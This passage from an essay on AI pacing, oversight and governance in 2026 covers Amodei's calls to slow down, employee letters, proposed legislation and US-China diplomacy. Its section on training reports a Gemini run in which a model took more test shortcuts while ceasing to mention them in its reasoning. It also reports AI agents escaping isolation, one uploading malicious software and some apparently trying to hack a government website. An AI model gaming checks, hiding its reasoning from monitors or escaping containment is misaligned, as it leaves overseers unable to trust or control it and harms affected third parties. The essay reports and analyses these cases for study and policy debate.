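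By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies had to slow how fast they improved their models, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. In November he wrote that it was necessary to "not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down". He now thought people could control the timing of AI as well as its direction. He also argued that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, and rejected the idea that it is fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

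He did not change his mind about stopping, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons mostly support the second objection. He wants the benefits of AI, thinks it can be built safely, and does not want authoritarian states to build it first. Only the last reason has much to do with whether stopping is feasible. He also promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be safe. One company can stop whatever the others do, so he must mean that it is infeasible to get everyone to stop together, which is a political claim that politicians could prove wrong.

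Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same race. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

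### What training instils

Kelly thought people had a great deal of control over the form of AI because they could train it as parents train a child. An accident at Google shows how such training can go wrong. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see what the model is doing. During training, developers also penalize models for taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem it is meant to check. In one training run, Google accidentally let the penalty depend on the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize a model's reasoning.

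Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words to do with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

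Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and so left 112 unmentioned. If 26 per cent more signs means 26 per cent more shortcuts, it took 1,260 at the end and left about 459 unmentioned, roughly four times as many. The number it mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth, from 888 to 801. The wording fell much more, which suggests that the model also wrote less about each shortcut it did mention.

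Training shaped the model, but not as anyone intended. The developers wanted it to stop taking shortcuts, and it partly learned to stop writing about them. In a similar run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the first run's penalty very probably caused the change. The run was small and not part of any product, and other models may behave differently.

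Kelly could point out that Google found the mistake, worked out the cause and published it, which is what he means by continual assessment and rapid correction. Google could do this because it could also detect shortcuts by examining the solutions. On a task where nobody can easily tell a shortcut from a real solution, the developers would have had only the reasoning to rely on.

The escape of an OpenAI agent in September is a plainer failure. According to 北京商报, the agent escaped even though its training already penalized this kind of escape. OpenAI decided to begin a new training run with more alignment work instead of restarting that one. The same newspaper reports that Anthropic checked more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity tests and found three in which a model had escaped, or about one in 47,000. Outside contractors had set up the isolation wrongly, so the models' training was not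 the only thing at fault. But one of the models uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and two affected companies did not know about the incidents until Anthropic told them.

OpenAI now wants companies to document why a training run is safe before they continue it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it says it would like this documentation to be as rigorous as it is in aviation or nuclear power, but doubts this is possible because models develop new and complicated behaviour at each level of capability. Developers therefore have a lot of influence over the form of an AI system, but less than Kelly's comparison with parents suggests. They also have trouble telling how much influence they have had, which was Winner's complaint about complicated systems in general.

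### Who gets a say

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on AI that automates AI research. They wanted the technical and political tools that would make a slowdown possible, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself. They argued that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Dafoe makes the same argument, but the signatories work under that pressure themselves. OpenAI replied, in a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, that the world might at some point need to pace AI. The AI Futures Project's blog quotes the view that the US government could already make American companies go slower, with hardly any preparation. If that is right, the main obstacle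 in Washington is a lack of will rather than a lack of tools.

The employees have influence because their companies still need them, and several had resigned before Altman raised the idea of a joint pause. That influence may not last, because AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies, though Google reported in October that people were still involved in its AI research. AI engineers may therefore lose influence, in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, before most other people do.

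Legislation would give a say to people who don't work for AI companies. Amodei wants a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and government power to block models that are too dangerous. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that the states have led so far. California, for example, passed a law in 2025 that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Congress may be too slow to matter. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, J. R. R. Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

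David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term usually means an industry's control over its regulators, which is one of Winner's signs of reverse adaptation. The charge has some merit. Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside the company, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost its competitors. Anthropic had also been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks when the essay appeared, so it had new shareholders to consider.

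The details of the plan fit the charge less well. Officials could block Anthropic's own models, states could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed every rule could still be sued for the harm it did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, often criticizes Anthropic but strongly agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability. Lifland, who thinks the plan is far too weak, also supports the power to block models. An industry that wanted a regulator it could control would probably have asked for something else, though a better test of the charge will be who writes the rules and staffs the agency.

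Diplomats have made less progress than one might expect given how fast AI is advancing. When Trump met Xi Jinping in September, they agreed to share information about the dangers of AI, and the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline is useful once something has gone wrong, but it doesn't slow AI development. Voice of America reported that after another meeting in November, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement included this.

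Trump had already said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and intended to stay ahead. AI companies usually give the opposite reason for not slowing down: their rivals are close behind. If a long lead and a short one are both reasons to keep going, probably no lead would persuade anyone to slow down. This supports Ellul's view that the race itself has become the goal. However, Trump also thought that fears of AI were exaggerated, and a president who took them more seriously could use the same lead to slow down.

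### Signs of reverse adaptation

One of Winner's five signs, control over regulators, can't yet apply to AI because there is no federal AI regulator. The evidence on the other four is mixed.

The clearest example is control over markets. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centres, equipment and energy, with some leases lasting up to 30 years. Long contracts like these were on Winner's list. Companies that have promised this much money need people to use a great deal of AI for decades, whatever those people come to want. Hughes would call this momentum, and none of the delays in 2026 affected it. But the companies could still use the buildings for less dangerous AI, so the spending makes AI hard to abandon but constrains its form much less.

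Anthropic's mission also shows some sign of having adapted to its means. Amodei says he founded the company to make AI safer across the whole industry, by setting an example that other companies would have to follow. He calls this a "race to the top". In his example, when enough job candidates tell a rival that they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, the rival takes an interest in the practice too. He also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. An organization founded to reduce a danger therefore has a continuing reason to build the most dangerous AI it can build safely. Mowshowitz objects that such a company encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as safety. Anthropic's situation resembles that of NASA when it looked for new missions to keep its team together, except that Amodei described the tension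 himself and has since made some sacrifice to slow down.

OpenAI did not have to create a need for Astra through advertising, since it had more customers than it could serve.

The last sign is a sense of crisis that appears when an organization needs support. Critics have accused Amodei of hype for warning about AI, and a company can profit from a reputation for making something frighteningly powerful. But unlike the Pentagon's weapons gaps, the escapes of 2026 embarrassed the organizations involved, and at least some of the evidence came from outside them. Transluce, an independent evaluator, reported that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.
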